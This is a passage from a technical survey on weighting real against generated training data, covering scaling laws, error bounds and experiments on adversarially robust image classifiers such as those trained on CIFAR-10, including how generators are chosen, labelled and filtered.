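Mixing helps less when β is small, because an error that falls slowly as data is added also falls slowly as mixing reduces the noise. Suppose β is 0.4 instead of 1 in the worked example, and the errors are still 0.100 for real data alone and 0.110 for generated data alone. The best α barely changes, from 0.52 to about 0.55, but the lowest error is 0.082 instead of 0.052.

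To test the law, Jain and colleagues trained models on each source alone and fitted the two learning curves. They used these curves to predict the error of mixtures at many values of α, then trained models on the mixtures, usually averaging ten runs. The fitted exponents varied widely.

| Real data | Substitute data | Model | Fitted β |
|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB film reviews | Rotten Tomatoes film reviews | logistic regression | 0.27 |
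| IMDB film reviews | Rotten Tomatoes film reviews | neural network | 0.37 |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | 9-layer residual network | 0.40 |
| simulated two-class data | same, with the class direction turned by 18° | logistic regression | 0.72 |
| simulated two-class data | same, with the class direction turned by 18° | small neural network | 0.79 |
| gene activity of female cancer patients | the same for male patients | survival regression | 1.55 |
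| simulated linear data | same, with perpendicular coefficients | ridge regression | 1.57 |

The CIFAR experiment is the closest to robust training. CIFAR-100 shares no images or classes with CIFAR-10, so a classifier trained on 10,000 CIFAR-10 images labeled each CIFAR-100 image with one of the ten CIFAR-10 classes. Based on the fitted curve, unlimited data of this kind would still leave an excess error of about 20 percentage points. The law still predicted the error of the mixtures well.

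In the last row, the substitute data follows a rule unrelated to the real data's rule, and mixing it in still lowered the error. The regression's own penalty on large coefficients was close to zero in the main runs, so the substitute data supplied regularisation that the model lacked. An ordinary penalty might have given much of the same benefit.

Scaling laws seldom predict the effect of a training setting such as α, so these tests are more demanding than most. Once fitted, the law can also be used to choose α. However, it assumes the same exponent for both data sources. The fits often gave two different exponents, and in those cases Jain and colleagues used the one from the real data. Errors also behaved oddly when the weight on real data was exactly zero, so they used α = 0.05 instead. The tests also included no substitute data from a generative model.

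### Generated data as a regulariser

When m is very large, the generated term in the objective hardly depends on which examples were drawn, so it acts as a fixed penalty of strength 1 − α on models that fit the generator's distribution badly. Jain and colleagues point this out, and Shidani and colleagues build their theory on it.

They start with a regression problem in which f is the function to be learned and g is the function that the generator uses to produce labels:

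$$\min_f\ \frac{\alpha}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big(y_i-f(x_i)\big)^2+(1-\alpha)\,\|f-g\|^2.$$

Here λ is the weight on the synthetic data, so λ = 1 − α. Ordinary ridge regression pulls f towards zero, whereas this objective pulls it towards g. In a simulation with only 15 noisy real points, strengthening the pull first lowered the error, because the generator suppressed noise, and then raised it once the generator's own errors outweighed this benefit. When g equalled the true function, the error did not rise, and the strongest pull was as good as any.

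For pooled data, their bound on the error gives a best ratio of generated to real examples of roughly

$$\frac{m}{n}\ \propto\ \left(\frac{1+\sigma^2/D}{n}\right)^{1/4},$$

where σ² is the noise in the real labels and D measures how far g is from the truth. Noisy labels and a good generator call for more generated data. The best m grows only as about the three-quarter power of n, so doubling the real data raises it by about two thirds, and the real share α should rise.

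### Wasserstein distance and the U-shaped bound

For more general models, Shidani and colleagues use the Wasserstein distance to measure the generator's mismatch. If we picture each distribution as a pile of sand, their version of this distance is the smallest root-mean-square distance that the sand must travel to turn one pile into the other. For the two Gaussian sources in the averaging problem, it is the distance between their means, so B is its square.

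Their bound on the expected loss has this structure:

$$\text{loss}\ \lesssim\ R^*+(1-\alpha)\,\xi W+\alpha S.$$

R* is now the lowest loss that any model in the chosen class can reach, W is the Wasserstein distance, and ξ reflects how sharply the loss can change as an input moves. S comes from the model's stability, meaning how much its loss can change when one real training example is replaced. The training loss on generated data does not depend on the real examples, which limits this change, so S shrinks as α falls. With a perfect generator, W is zero and the bound is lowest at α = 0, which is reasonable because the theory assumes unlimited generated data.

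The bound is better for explaining the shape of the curve than for calculating α. S grows without limit as α approaches 1, although the loss of a model trained on real data alone stays finite, so the bound can't be used to judge whether adding any generated data is worthwhile. The bound also improves very slowly with more data when the images vary in many independent directions. With 18 directions, the quantity that drives S has to fall about a thousandfold for S to halve.

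Wasserstein distance may also count differences that don't increase the error. *High-Dimensional Analysis of Synthetic Data Selection* proves that, for linear models, a difference in covariance between the generated and target data affects the error, while a difference in means does not. The bias term of Jain and colleagues fits this finding better than a distance between whole distributions, because it counts only how far the synthetic data shifts the model's parameters. But it is harder to measure, since it depends on the best model for real data, which is unknown.

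### Where the classical bound goes wrong

Standard learning theory has an older way to bound the error of pooled data. It adds a sampling error, proportional to 1/√(n + m), to a discrepancy b multiplied by the generated share. The discrepancy is the largest gap in average loss between the two distributions for any model in the class. Since α = n/(n + m) under pooling, the bound can be written as

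$$\frac{c}{\sqrt n}\,\sqrt{\alpha}+(1-\alpha)\,b.$$

This curve is concave in α, so its lowest point is always at one end. Take c/√n = 0.3 and b = 0.2. The bound is 0.3 for real data alone, 0.2 for unlimited generated data, and 0.312 for an equal mixture, which is higher than either. Shidani and colleagues show that minimizing the bound always means using no generated data if b exceeds c/√n, and as much as possible otherwise.

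That advice contradicts the exact result for averages, where pooling did best with 1,000 generated examples. The bias term in the classical bound grows in proportion to the generated share, but in the actual squared error it grows with the square of that share. The first few generated examples therefore add almost no error from bias but already reduce the noise. The all-or-nothing rule applies to pooling without a limit on m. If m is fixed and α is free, one version of the classical argument gives intermediate weights in some cases.

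### The CIFAR-10 and brain-scan experiments

On CIFAR-10, Shidani and colleagues trained a small classifier on 500 real images plus varying numbers of images from a diffusion model. They trained the diffusion model on separate images, so it added information that the classifier's 500 images lacked. With the best generator, accuracy kept rising over the range they tried, with no U-shape. With generators they had degraded with noise, the gains shrank or turned into losses. The results also differed between classes, because the generator drew some classes better than others. This supports the claim that a worse generator deserves less weight.

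The U-shape is clearer in their experiment on brain scans, where a network learned to outline the lesions of multiple sclerosis. It trained on 100 real scans, or about 4,500 image slices, and between a quarter and eight times as many generated slices. Pooling these slices corresponds to values of α from 0.8 down to 0.11. As the share of generated slices grew, validation loss fell and then rose, and it was lowest at about two generated slices for each real one, or α = 0.33. Adding more real slices instead lowered the loss throughout. When Shidani and colleagues stopped the diffusion model early, so that its images stayed noisy, the U became sharper and the best ratio of generated to real slices became smaller. Repeating the runs with three random seeds gave the same pattern.

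Their regression formula predicted a best ratio of 1.96 for these scans, very close to the observed 2. But that figure depends on the scale of the pixel values. After the usual rescaling to unit variance, the same formula gives 0.12, which would put α at 0.89 instead of 0.34. Shidani and colleagues list this dependence as a limitation, and it makes the close match weak evidence of the formula's accuracy. The observed α is also near the 0.3 that Wang and colleagues used for robust training on CIFAR-10, but this may be a coincidence, since the loss, the task and the amount of data all differ.

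In a further test, the real training scans came from one contractor and the validation scans from another, so the real data was biased too. The generator had learned from the second contractor's scans. Clean generated scans helped considerably, but noisy ones helped less than additional real scans from the first contractor. The case for a high α therefore depends on the real training data matching the data the model will be used on.

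In both experiments the generated images joined the training set, so every added image also lowered α. The brain-scan curve thus corresponds to the pooling column of the worked example, where the error rises again after 1,000 generated examples, rather than the column for the best α, where it never rises. The curve shows that generated data can get too much weight, but these runs didn't test whether a larger generated set would hurt at a fixed α. *Learning with Synthetic Data via SGD in High-Dimensional Linear Regression* (2026) finds a similar split for SGD on mixed data, where more generated examples reduce the noise but the generator's mismatch sets a floor that the error generally cannot go below.

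## Why robust training gains more from generated data than ordinary training

In the averaging problem, a generator that had learned only from the real examples did not help, because it repeated their noise. But Gowal and colleagues showed on CIFAR-10 that such generators do help in robust training. Even unrealistic images drawn at random from a Gaussian distribution gave a small improvement.

Xing and colleagues attribute robust training's larger gain from generated data to two differences from ordinary training. First, errors in the pseudo-labels do less damage in robust training. Second, the best robust model depends on how the inputs are distributed, which a learner can study without labels.

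### Label cost and generator cost

The analysis covers linear and logistic regression trained in two stages. In the first stage, ordinary training on n real examples produces a labeller with parameters θ̂, which assigns pseudo-labels to m generated inputs. In regression, a pseudo-label is the labeller's prediction plus random noise like that in the real labels. In classification, it is a random draw from the predicted class probabilities. The second stage is adversarial training on the real and pseudo-labelled data.

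Let θ₀ be the true parameters, θ_ε the parameters with the lowest possible adversarial risk (the expected loss under attack), and θ̃ the result of the second stage. For large n, the excess adversarial risk of θ̃ over θ_ε is about half the squared distance between them, measured with the matrix H of second derivatives of the adversarial risk. That distance has two sources:

$$\tilde\theta-\theta_\varepsilon\ \approx\ \underbrace{(1-\alpha)\,T_\varepsilon\,(\hat\theta-\theta_0)}_{\text{label error}}\ -\ \underbrace{H^{-1}\big[\alpha\,\bar g_r+(1-\alpha)\,\bar g_g\big]}_{\text{input error}}$$

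The matrix T_ε describes how an error in the labeller carries over to the robust model. The vectors ḡ_r and ḡ_g are the average gradients of the adversarial loss at θ_ε over the real and generated inputs, computed as if the true model had supplied every label. Xing and colleagues pool the two sets here, so α is n/(n + m).

The excess risk is the sum of a label term, a generator term and a cross term. The label term is half the expected squared size of the label error, and the generator term is half the expected squared size of the input error, with both sizes measured using H. Raising α now lowers the label term as well as the generator's bias.

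### At ε = 0 the pseudo-labels change nothing

Without an attack, T_ε is the identity matrix, so the labeller's error passes to the final model in full. The labeller, θ̂, minimizes the ordinary loss on the real data. It also minimizes the expected loss on the generated data, because it produced those labels. Any weighted sum of the two losses therefore has its minimum at θ̂. For example, if the true slope of a line is 2 and the real data give an estimate of 1.9, a million points labelled with the slope 1.9 will give 1.9 again.

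This holds for every α and for any generator whose inputs vary in all directions. With a small generated set, the random noise in the pseudo-labels even makes the estimate slightly worse.

The argument holds only when the pseudo-labels are fixed and the final model is the same kind as the labeller. Xing and colleagues point out that updating the pseudo-labels during training can improve ordinary accuracy. A generator that has seen other data can also help, as in the CIFAR-10 experiment by Shidani and colleagues. The theory therefore rules out one way for ordinary training to gain from generated data, but not every way.

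### Under attack, label errors matter less

The ordinary squared loss depends only on the difference between the model's parameters and the labeller's, so an error in either has the same effect. An attack breaks this symmetry. If the attacker can move the input a distance ε in any direction, the prediction x·θ can shift by ε‖θ‖, and the loss becomes (|x·θ − y| + ε‖θ‖)². The extra term depends on the model being trained and not on the labeller. For Gaussian inputs with covariance matrix Σ and label noise of variance σ², the average is

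$$R_\varepsilon(\theta)=v^2+2c\,\varepsilon\,v\,\|\theta\|+\varepsilon^2\|\theta\|^2,\qquad v^2=(\theta-\theta_0)^\top\Sigma(\theta-\theta_0)+\sigma^2,$$

where c = √(2/π), or about 0.80.

One case is simple enough to work out by hand. Suppose the inputs are uncorrelated with variance 1, n is much larger than the dimension d, and a perfect generator supplies unlimited inputs, so that α is effectively zero. Ignoring errors along θ₀ itself, which is one direction out of d, the excess risk of the two-stage model divided by that of adversarial training on the real data alone is

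$$\frac{\sigma^2}{v^2}\cdot\frac{(1+ck)^2}{1+2ck+k^2},\qquad k=\frac{\varepsilon\|\theta_\varepsilon\|}{v},$$

with v taken at θ_ε. At ε = 0 the ratio is 1. For any larger ε it is below 1, because c is below 1 and v is above σ. The table uses a θ₀ of length 1 and a noise variance of 0.25.

| ε | Length of the best robust θ relative to θ₀ | Excess risk of two-stage training relative to real data only |
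|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.25 | 0.88 | 0.91 |
| 0.5 | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| 1 | 0.17 | 0.27 |

The generator in this example is perfect, so all the excess risk is label cost. At ε = 1 the attack is so strong that the best robust model hardly uses its inputs, so the last row is closer to a limiting case than a practical one. In the simulations by Xing and colleagues, the label cost also falls relative to the risk of real-only adversarial training as ε grows.

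### Under attack, the input distribution matters more

The covariance of the inputs has no effect on the best ordinary model, which is θ₀ in every case. The best robust model is

$$\theta_\varepsilon=(\Sigma+\lambda I)^{-1}\Sigma\,\theta_0,$$

where λ is positive and grows with ε. If the inputs are uncorrelated, an input with variance s keeps a fraction s/(s + λ) of its true coefficient.

Suppose two inputs have variances 4 and 0.25, both true coefficients are 1, and the noise has variance 1. At ε = 0.77, λ is about 1, and the robust coefficients are 0.8 and 0.2. The robust model relies much less on the second input because an attacker can easily change it by more than it normally varies. A learner that wrongly estimated the second variance as 1 would give that input a coefficient of about 0.54 instead of 0.2, even with the exact θ₀.

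Estimating Σ takes inputs but no labels. Xing, Zhang and Cheng (2020), in *Adversarially Robust Estimate and Risk Analysis in Linear Regression*, worked out how much extra unlabelled inputs from the real distribution can help. With n labelled and m unlabelled examples, the smallest achievable worst-case squared error in θ_ε is of the order

$$\max\left(\frac{d\sigma^2}{n},\ \frac{dR^2}{n+m}\right),$$

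where R is an upper limit on the length of θ₀. The first term comes from the labels and the second from the covariance.

With d = 100, n = 1,000, σ² = 0.1 and R = 1, the two terms are 0.01 and 0.1, ignoring constants. Adding 9,000 unlabelled inputs reduces the second term to 0.01. Further unlabelled inputs can't bring the error below the 0.01 due to label noise. If the labels have no noise, ordinary regression recovers θ₀ exactly once n reaches d, but the robust estimate still has an error because Σ is uncertain.

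The gain has two limits. The same paper also considers an attack on the noise-free response x·θ₀, for which the best robust model is identical to θ₀ until ε passes a threshold, about 0.80 for uncorrelated inputs of variance 1. Below that threshold, knowing the covariance does not help. *Unlabeled Data Help* (Xing, Song and Cheng, 2022) notes that in a fixed dimension with noisy labels, unlabelled inputs lower the error only by a constant factor, so it still falls as 1/n, where n is the number of labelled examples.

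### Ideal, good and poor generators

An ideal generator draws from the real input distribution, so the average gradient ḡ_g approaches zero as m grows. The error from the generator then vanishes, and only the error from the labels remains. Xing and colleagues treat the unlabelled photographs used by Carmon and colleagues as output from an ideal generator, although a web collection matches CIFAR-10 only approximately.

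Their example of a good generator shows how one trained on the real set can still help robust training. Suppose the inputs are Gaussian, their coordinates have a natural order, and the correlation between two coordinates shrinks as the distance between them grows. Plain adversarial training has no obvious way to use this. A generator can use it by estimating the covariance from the real examples with a method that assumes distant coordinates are only weakly correlated, then drawing new inputs from a Gaussian with that covariance.

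The specialised estimate can be much more accurate than the ordinary sample covariance, whose squared error is of order d/n. If the total correlation beyond distance k falls at least as fast as 1/k, the specialised estimate's squared error is of order n^(−2/3). For n = 10,000 and d = 1,000, ignoring constants, the error falls from 0.1 to about 0.002. The error from the generator is then negligible next to the error from the labels. The generator adds an assumption about correlations rather than new observations, and adversarial training uses that assumption through the generated data. An image generator may help in a similar way, since its design favours pictures with realistic structure, but the proof covers only the Gaussian case.

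With a poor generator, ḡ_g does not approach zero, and pooling unlimited generated data with the real data leads to a bad model. A small generated set can still help, because the error depends on the square of the bias it introduces, as in the averaging problem. This is one explanation for the small gain from Gaussian images.

As in the theory of Jain and colleagues, generated images count as biased only if they shift the average gradient. Here that is the gradient of the adversarial loss at θ_ε, and even convincing images can shift it.

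Xing and colleagues also prove that with the best weight, a larger generated set always lowers the risk when ε is above zero. Their weight w applies to each generated example, so α = n/(n + wm). As m grows, w can be reduced to keep wm, and therefore α, constant. The bias term then stays the same while the noise from the generated sample shrinks. Choosing the best w for the larger m cannot raise the risk above this level. If the generator or the labeller is imperfect, they expect the best w to be below 1, which gives real data more weight than pooling does, and their simulation results are consistent with this.

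They tested the effects of generator quality and pseudo-labels on deep networks by training a classifier to separate CIFAR-10 airplanes from cars. Unlabelled pictures of airplanes and cars stood in for the output of an ideal generator, and pictures from the other eight classes for that of a poor one. Adding more airplane and car pictures improved robust accuracy, and adding a small number of pictures from the other classes helped slightly. Pseudo-labelled pictures helped about as much as the same number with true labels, which suggests that labelling errors do little harm and matches what Carmon and colleagues found on SVHN.

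### How far the assumptions reach

A deep network trained on CIFAR-10 meets none of the theorem's conditions. The theorem assumes a linear or logistic model that matches the true relationship between inputs and labels, and far more real examples than dimensions. It also assumes that the attack is measured by straight-line distance, whereas most image experiments limit the change to each pixel separately.

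The general theorem also assumes that the generator is independent of the real set. In practice the generator usually learns from that set, which is the case that makes generated data puzzling. The theorem doesn't cover this case, so each such generator needs its own proof. Xing and colleagues give one for the Gaussian generator with the estimated covariance.

The most restrictive condition concerns m. The size of the generator's average gradient must be much smaller than

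$$\frac{n+m}{m\,\log n}.$$

If the bias is of order 1, the number of generated images, m, must stay well below n/log n, where n is the number of real images. As a rough guide, that limit is about 4,600 generated images for n = 50,000. Robust training on CIFAR-10 uses a million or more. For sets of that size, the bias can be at most about 1/log n, or 0.09, so the theorem applies only if the generator is nearly unbiased. The result that a larger m always helps depends on the same condition.

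These formulas are useful because they separate the error that a better labeller would reduce from the error that a better generator would reduce. It would be wrong to use them to set α in image training.

### High dimensions and two-layer networks

In *Adversarial Training with Generated Data in High-Dimensional Regression*, Xing (2023) lets the dimension d and the number of real examples n grow at a fixed ratio, instead of assuming that n is much larger than d. The second stage uses only generated data, in unlimited supply, so α = 0. In simulations with 100 real examples and ε = 0.3, two-stage training beat ordinary training, and it also beat adversarial training on the real examples once d/n was large. Since the second stage did not use the real examples directly, the gain came entirely through the labeller and the extra inputs.

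In this setting the labeller needs a ridge penalty, which shrinks its coefficients, and the best penalty for robust training differs from the best for ordinary accuracy. With 50 real examples in 200 dimensions, the best penalty was near 0 without an attack, about 1 at ε = 0.3 and about 3 at ε = 0.5. The table shows the adversarial risk after choosing the penalty by cross-validation (testing on held-out examples), using either ordinary or adversarial error.

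| ε | Penalty chosen by ordinary error | Penalty chosen by adversarial error | Best penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.887 | 0.887 | 0.874 |
| 0.5 | 1.008 | 0.975 | 0.965 |
| 0.7 | 1.114 | 1.027 | 1.019 |

The adversarial risk grows with both the length of θ and its distance from θ₀. Noise in the labeller increases both, while shrinking the labeller reduces the length, so stronger shrinkage helps under attack. The labeller with the best ordinary accuracy is therefore not always the best source of pseudo-labels.

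*Adversarial Training in High-Dimensional Regression* (Xing, 2025) extends the analysis to two-layer networks. The first stage is again high-dimensional, while the second has many more examples than dimensions. The attack stays at a moderate strength, whereas many earlier analyses let it shrink towards zero. The networks predict about as well as a linear model with a particular ridge penalty, which differs between the two stages. This makes the linear results more credible for simple networks. But a network that behaves like penalised linear regression is still very different from a deep image classifier, which learns its own features.

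### A bound on how robustness transfers

Sehwag, Mahloujifar and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Learning Meets Generative Models*, take a different approach that works for any classifier, including deep networks. They define average robustness as the mean distance from an example to the nearest input that the classifier gets wrong. For a classifier h, a real distribution D and a generated distribution G with the same class proportions, they prove that

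$$\big|\,\mathrm{Rob}(h,G)-\mathrm{Rob}(h,D)\,\big|\ \le\ W_{\text{cond}}(D,G).$$

The right-hand side is a conditional Wasserstein distance, which is the Wasserstein distance within each class, averaged over the classes. It uses the mean distance moved instead of the root-mean-square distance.

The proof pairs every real example with a generated one from its class. The distance from the real example to its nearest misclassified input is at most the distance to its partner plus the distance from the partner to the partner's nearest misclassified input. Averaging over all pairs gives one half of the inequality, and swapping the roles of D and G gives the other.

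For a mixture with a real share α, the bound shrinks to (1 − α)W_cond. Sehwag and colleagues remark that the real share is usually very small, so adding real data hardly changes the bound. That is true when the real and generated data are pooled, but with α fixed at 0.4, the bound is 40% lower than for generated data alone.

The theorem gives an upper limit on the damage from the generator's mismatch, but choosing α to minimise that limit would always give α = 1, where it is zero. The limit leaves out the gap between robustness on the training examples and robustness on new ones from the same distribution. Generated data help mainly by reducing that gap, and the theorem doesn't describe how the reduction depends on α.

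Average robustness also differs from robust accuracy. Suppose one classifier has every example at distance 0.5 from its nearest error, and another has half its examples at 0 and half at 1. Both have an average robustness of 0.5, but at ε = 0.4 the first has a robust accuracy of 100% and the second 50%, so a bound on the average doesn't directly limit the loss in robust accuracy. The distance between the real and generated distributions is also hard to estimate from samples of images. For any classifier, some generated distribution makes the bound exact, but a particular training method might transfer robustness much better than the bound suggests.

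The theorem is more useful for choosing a generator than for choosing the weight. Sehwag and colleagues adversarially trained the same network on a million images from each of seven generators, without real images. Robust accuracy on the CIFAR-10 test set ranged from 32.4% to 53.1%, compared with 48.7% for training on the 50,000 real images. They also ranked the generators using a substitute for the Wasserstein distance, based on how easily a classifier can tell slightly altered real and generated images apart. This ranking matched the order of robust accuracy for all seven. They chose the weight by search and found that α = 0.4 worked best.

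## Preparing and checking the generated data

How well a mixture works depends on the generated images as well as on α, as the spread in results among Sehwag and colleagues' seven generators shows. Preparing the images takes five steps: train or obtain a generator, draw images from it, label them, discard the unsuitable ones, and check the rest against real images.

### Four conditions for an ideal generated set

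Gowal and colleagues worked out what these steps should ideally produce. They looked for conditions under which a robust classifier trained only on generated images, with labels from an ordinary classifier (the labeller), would be as robust as one trained on unlimited real images with true labels. The conditions depend on the robust classifier's capacity, meaning the range of functions it can represent.

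| Condition | Meaning | Limited capacity | Unlimited capacity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Accurate labeller | Every realistic image gets its true label | yes | yes |
| 2. Matching distribution | Realistic images occur as often as they do in reality | yes | no |
| 3. No samples that fool the labeller | No generated image lies within ε of a realistic one and gets a different label | no | yes |
| 4. Sufficient coverage | Every kind of realistic image has a non-zero chance of appearing | no | yes |

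Conditions 1 and 2 are enough for a network with limited capacity, because the two training objectives are identical when the images and the labels both match reality. A small network has to accept errors on some images to get others right, so unrealistic images in the training set reduce its accuracy on realistic ones. A network with unlimited capacity can fit both, and conditions 1, 3 and 4 are then enough. Condition 3 prevents unrealistic images from contradicting realistic ones, and condition 4 ensures that every kind of realistic image eventually appears.

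Gowal and colleagues use the second set of conditions to explain why even blurry Gaussian images improve robustness. The explanation is only approximate because condition 4 fails. They drew these images from a 200-dimensional summary of each class, but a CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 pixel values, so their method can reproduce almost no real photograph exactly.

The proof also needs more distance between classes than condition 3 provides. Suppose a generated image lies 1.5ε from a realistic image of another class. That satisfies condition 3, but an attacker can move both images to the point halfway between them, and no classifier can give that point both labels. The distance would have to be more than 2ε to rule out such conflicts.

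The conditions are sufficient but not necessary. They describe training on generated data alone, so they don't establish when a mixture of real and generated data outperforms the real training set.

The claim about capacity has some experimental support. Gowal and colleagues treated images from BigGAN, one of their generators, as the real data. They trained networks on 99% Gaussian images and 1% BigGAN images, and raised the number of classes among the BigGAN images from none to ten. Larger networks gained more from the added classes, and with all ten, the largest network was 17.4 points more robust than the smallest on new BigGAN images. When they raised the share of BigGAN images instead, every network came close to perfect robustness and size mattered little. But BigGAN images are unusually easy to classify under attack, so real photographs are unlikely to give such high scores.

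On ImageNet, adding 5 million generated images raised robust accuracy by 0.9 points for a 152-layer network but only 0.2 points for a 50-layer one, which also fits the argument.

### Training the generator and drawing images

Gowal and colleagues compared four generators and a simple Gaussian model, each fitted only to the original CIFAR-10 training images. BigGAN and StyleGAN2 are generative adversarial networks, which learn to produce images that a second network can't distinguish from real ones. VDVAE is a variational autoencoder, which learns to compress images into a code and to turn random codes back into images. DDPM is an early diffusion model. To make the Gaussian images, they reduced each training image to 200 coordinates, computed the mean and covariance of the 5,000 images in each class, drew new points from the matching Gaussian, and converted those points back into images. They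 took 100,000 images per class from each source.

A generator trained on other data can help much more, but the method then depends on extra data. Wang and colleagues reached 23.4% robust accuracy on TinyImageNet, a subset of ImageNet, with images from a diffusion model trained only on TinyImageNet, and 31.3% with images from one trained on ImageNet. The best mixing weights also differed (0.4 and 0.2, respectively), but most of the eight-point gap presumably comes from the additional photographs used to train the second generator.

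Using a diffusion model also requires choosing the number of denoising steps. More steps take longer and, up to a point, give better images. Wang and colleagues measured quality with the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which compares the mean and covariance of features that a pretrained network called Inception extracts from the generated and real images. Lower scores are better. They generated a million CIFAR-10 images at each setting, both with a class-conditional model, which receives the desired class as an input, and with an unconditional one, and trained the same robust classifier on each set.

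| Denoising steps | FID, class-conditional | Robust accuracy | FID, unconditional | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 35.5 | 57.8% | 37.8 | 57.2% |
| 10 | 2.48 | 62.8% | 2.64 | 61.9% |
| 20 | 1.82 | 63.4% | 1.96 | 62.5% |
| 40 | 1.88 | 63.0% | 2.01 | 62.2% |

Twenty sampling steps gave the best FID and the best robust accuracy for both models. Using 40 steps made the results slightly worse and doubled the time needed to generate 5 million class-conditional images, from 11 to 22 hours on four A100 processors. In another test with one fixed diffusion model, better sampling methods lowered FID from 10.1 to 4.0 and then 3.0, while robust accuracy rose from 60.5% to 61.3% and then 61.5%. FID is therefore a useful guide to sampler settings as long as the generator stays the same.

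### Labelling

Unconditional generators produce images without labels, so Gowal and colleagues labelled the DDPM images with an ordinary classifier trained on the real training set. The classifier's accuracy on real test images was 95.7% for CIFAR-10 and 96.5% for SVHN, but only 80.0% for CIFAR-100.

To see how much label quality matters, they labelled a million DDPM images with classifiers of different accuracy. More accurate labellers led to more robust models. But even with a 74.47% accurate labeller, a WRN-28-10 network with 36 million parameters reached 58.15% robust accuracy, compared with an average of 54.4% without generated data. Its best result with the 95.7% accurate labeller, at any α, was 60.73%. Six times as many labelling errors therefore lowered robust accuracy by at most about 2.6 points, which agrees with the theoretical result that label errors matter less under attack.

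A class-conditional generator makes the labeller unnecessary, because the requested class serves as the label. In experiments by Wang and colleagues, replacing an unconditional generator with a class-conditional one improved robust accuracy by 0.9 points and clean accuracy by 1.4 points at 20 steps. The main reason is probably more accurate labels rather than the lower FID they point to, since class-conditional images made with 10 steps had a worse FID than unconditional images made with 20 (2.48 against 1.96) but still gave higher robust accuracy (62.8% against 62.5%) and clean accuracy (91.0% against 89.8%). The two models may also differ in which images they produce.

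### Filtering by confidence

A common filter keeps the images that an ordinary classifier recognises with the most confidence. Gowal and colleagues applied it to images from BigGAN and VDVAE, keeping the top million of 5 million, with equal numbers per class. They didn't filter the DDPM images.

The filter improved VDVAE's FID from 36.9 to 26.4 but worsened BigGAN's from 11.1 to 13.8. A plausible reason is that VDVAE produces many failed images, which the filter removes, while BigGAN produces few failures but little variety, which the filter reduces further.

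Wang and colleagues used the same filter when they needed only a million images, and kept everything when they needed more. At α = 0.3 and with equal training time, the best million out of 5 million images gave 63.4% robust accuracy, while an unfiltered set of 5 million gave 64.1%. With a generator this good, keeping all the images worked better than filtering them. The extra images cost little to store and need not lengthen training.

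### Selecting images near the decision boundary

Ghosh, Xu and Zhang (2025), in *Efficient Semi-Supervised Adversarial Training via Latent Clustering-Based Data Reduction*, proposed nearly the opposite filter. They wanted to shrink the extra data without losing robustness, and expected images near a decision boundary, where a small alteration can change the model's prediction, to be the most useful.

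Their simplest method keeps the images with the lowest confidence. Their best method passes every extra image through the labeller, takes the features from its second-to-last layer, and groups them with k-means clustering. An image almost equally far from the two nearest cluster centres probably lies near a boundary, so the method keeps the images for which these two distances differ least.

Keeping only boundary images led to overfitting, so Ghosh and colleagues filled part of the set with random images from the rest. When they kept 20% of the generated CIFAR-10 images, the best share of boundary images was 40%. (Their γ is the mixing weight, called α here, and their α is the fraction of extra images kept.)

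The table shows robust accuracy under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10, with one million DDPM images to choose from. Accuracy was 49.2% when training without generated images and 58.4% when training on all one million.

| Share of generated images kept | Random choice | Lowest confidence | k-means |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 49.6% | 50.7% | 52.5% |
| 10% | 52.6% | 54.1% | 55.8% |
| 20% | 54.2% | 55.0% | 57.2% |

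K-means selection clearly beats random choice at every size. On SVHN, 20% of the images did as well as the full set (75.3% against 75.2%). On CIFAR-10, they fell 1.2 points short of the full set, so the paper's phrase "nearly identical" slightly overstates that result.

Training time fell from 57 to about 15 hours, mainly because the runs on selected images peaked after 100 epochs instead of 400. Stopping earlier saves part of that time even without selection. When Ghosh and colleagues stopped the run on all million images at epoch 100, it had already reached 55.9%, so selection added 1.3 points at equal training time. They repeated the comparison with the 500,000 web photographs collected by Carmon and colleagues. The full set reached 57.6% at epoch 100, practically the same as the 57.8% reached with the selected fifth. For the photographs, selection saved storage but hardly any training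 time compared with a shorter run on the full set.

An experiment on medical images gave a similar result, but it is weak evidence. It used chest X-rays from COVID patients and an outside set of unlabelled X-rays. Keeping 10% of the outside set, chosen by k-means, gave 56% robust accuracy, compared with 53% for a random 10% and 58% for the full set. The test set had only about 170 images, so the three-point gap between k-means and random selection is about five images.

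Selection still requires generating the full set first, which took 3.9 hours for a million images and would take 16 days for 100 million on a single processor. Ghosh and colleagues therefore fine-tuned the diffusion model to produce boundary images directly. They added a term to its training loss that grows with the difference between an image's distances to the two nearest cluster centres. With 200,000 images made this way, robust accuracy was 57.4%, and the whole process took 15.7 hours, compared with 19.1 hours with selection and 61 hours with the full set. Fine-tuning for too many epochs made the images worse and less varied.

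Selection also interacts with the mixing weight. With pooling, cutting a million generated images to 200,000 raises α on CIFAR-10 from 0.048 to 0.2, so a gain might come from the new weight rather than the choice of images. With batch mixing, α stays the same, but each remaining generated image counts five times as much.

### Guiding the generator to separate the classes

Ouyang and colleagues steer the generator in a different direction, towards images whose classes are easy to tell apart. Their argument starts from the Gaussian model in which the two classes have means μ and −μ. Suppose the generator places them at cμ and −cμ instead. A linear classifier needs only the direction of μ, and a larger c makes that direction stand out more from the noise. They prove that

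$$\tilde n\ \ge\ \frac{288\,n}{c}\,\varepsilon^2\sqrt{\frac dn}$$

generated examples are enough for a small robust error when n labelled real examples train the labeller and the dimension d is large compared with n. Doubling c halves this number. In a simulation with 100 dimensions, ten generated examples gave a robust accuracy of 65.6% at c = 1 and 76.0% at c = 1.5. Ten real examples gave 68.4%.

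Setting c = 1.5 in the generator deliberately breaks condition 2. This does no harm here because increasing the distance between the classes does not move the best ordinary boundary, but with photographs, breaking the condition could move it.

For images, the method adds a contrastive loss to each denoising step. This loss is low when an image's features are close to those of a chosen partner and far from those of other images in the batch. The generator moves each image slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. This guidance can change what an image shows, including its class. The diffusion model for CIFAR-10 was unconditional, so Ouyang and colleagues used a classifier to label its images afterwards.

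The table shows their CIFAR-10 results under AutoAttack, averaged over three runs. Without generated data, robust accuracy was 50.4%. DDIM is a faster way of sampling from a model like DDPM.

| Generated images | DDIM | DDIM with guidance | DDPM | DDPM with guidance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50,000 | 56.3% | 56.6% | 56.3% | 56.2% |
| 200,000 | 57.8% | 58.2% | 58.3% | 58.6% |
| 1 million | 59.9% | 60.0% | 59.0% | 59.7% |

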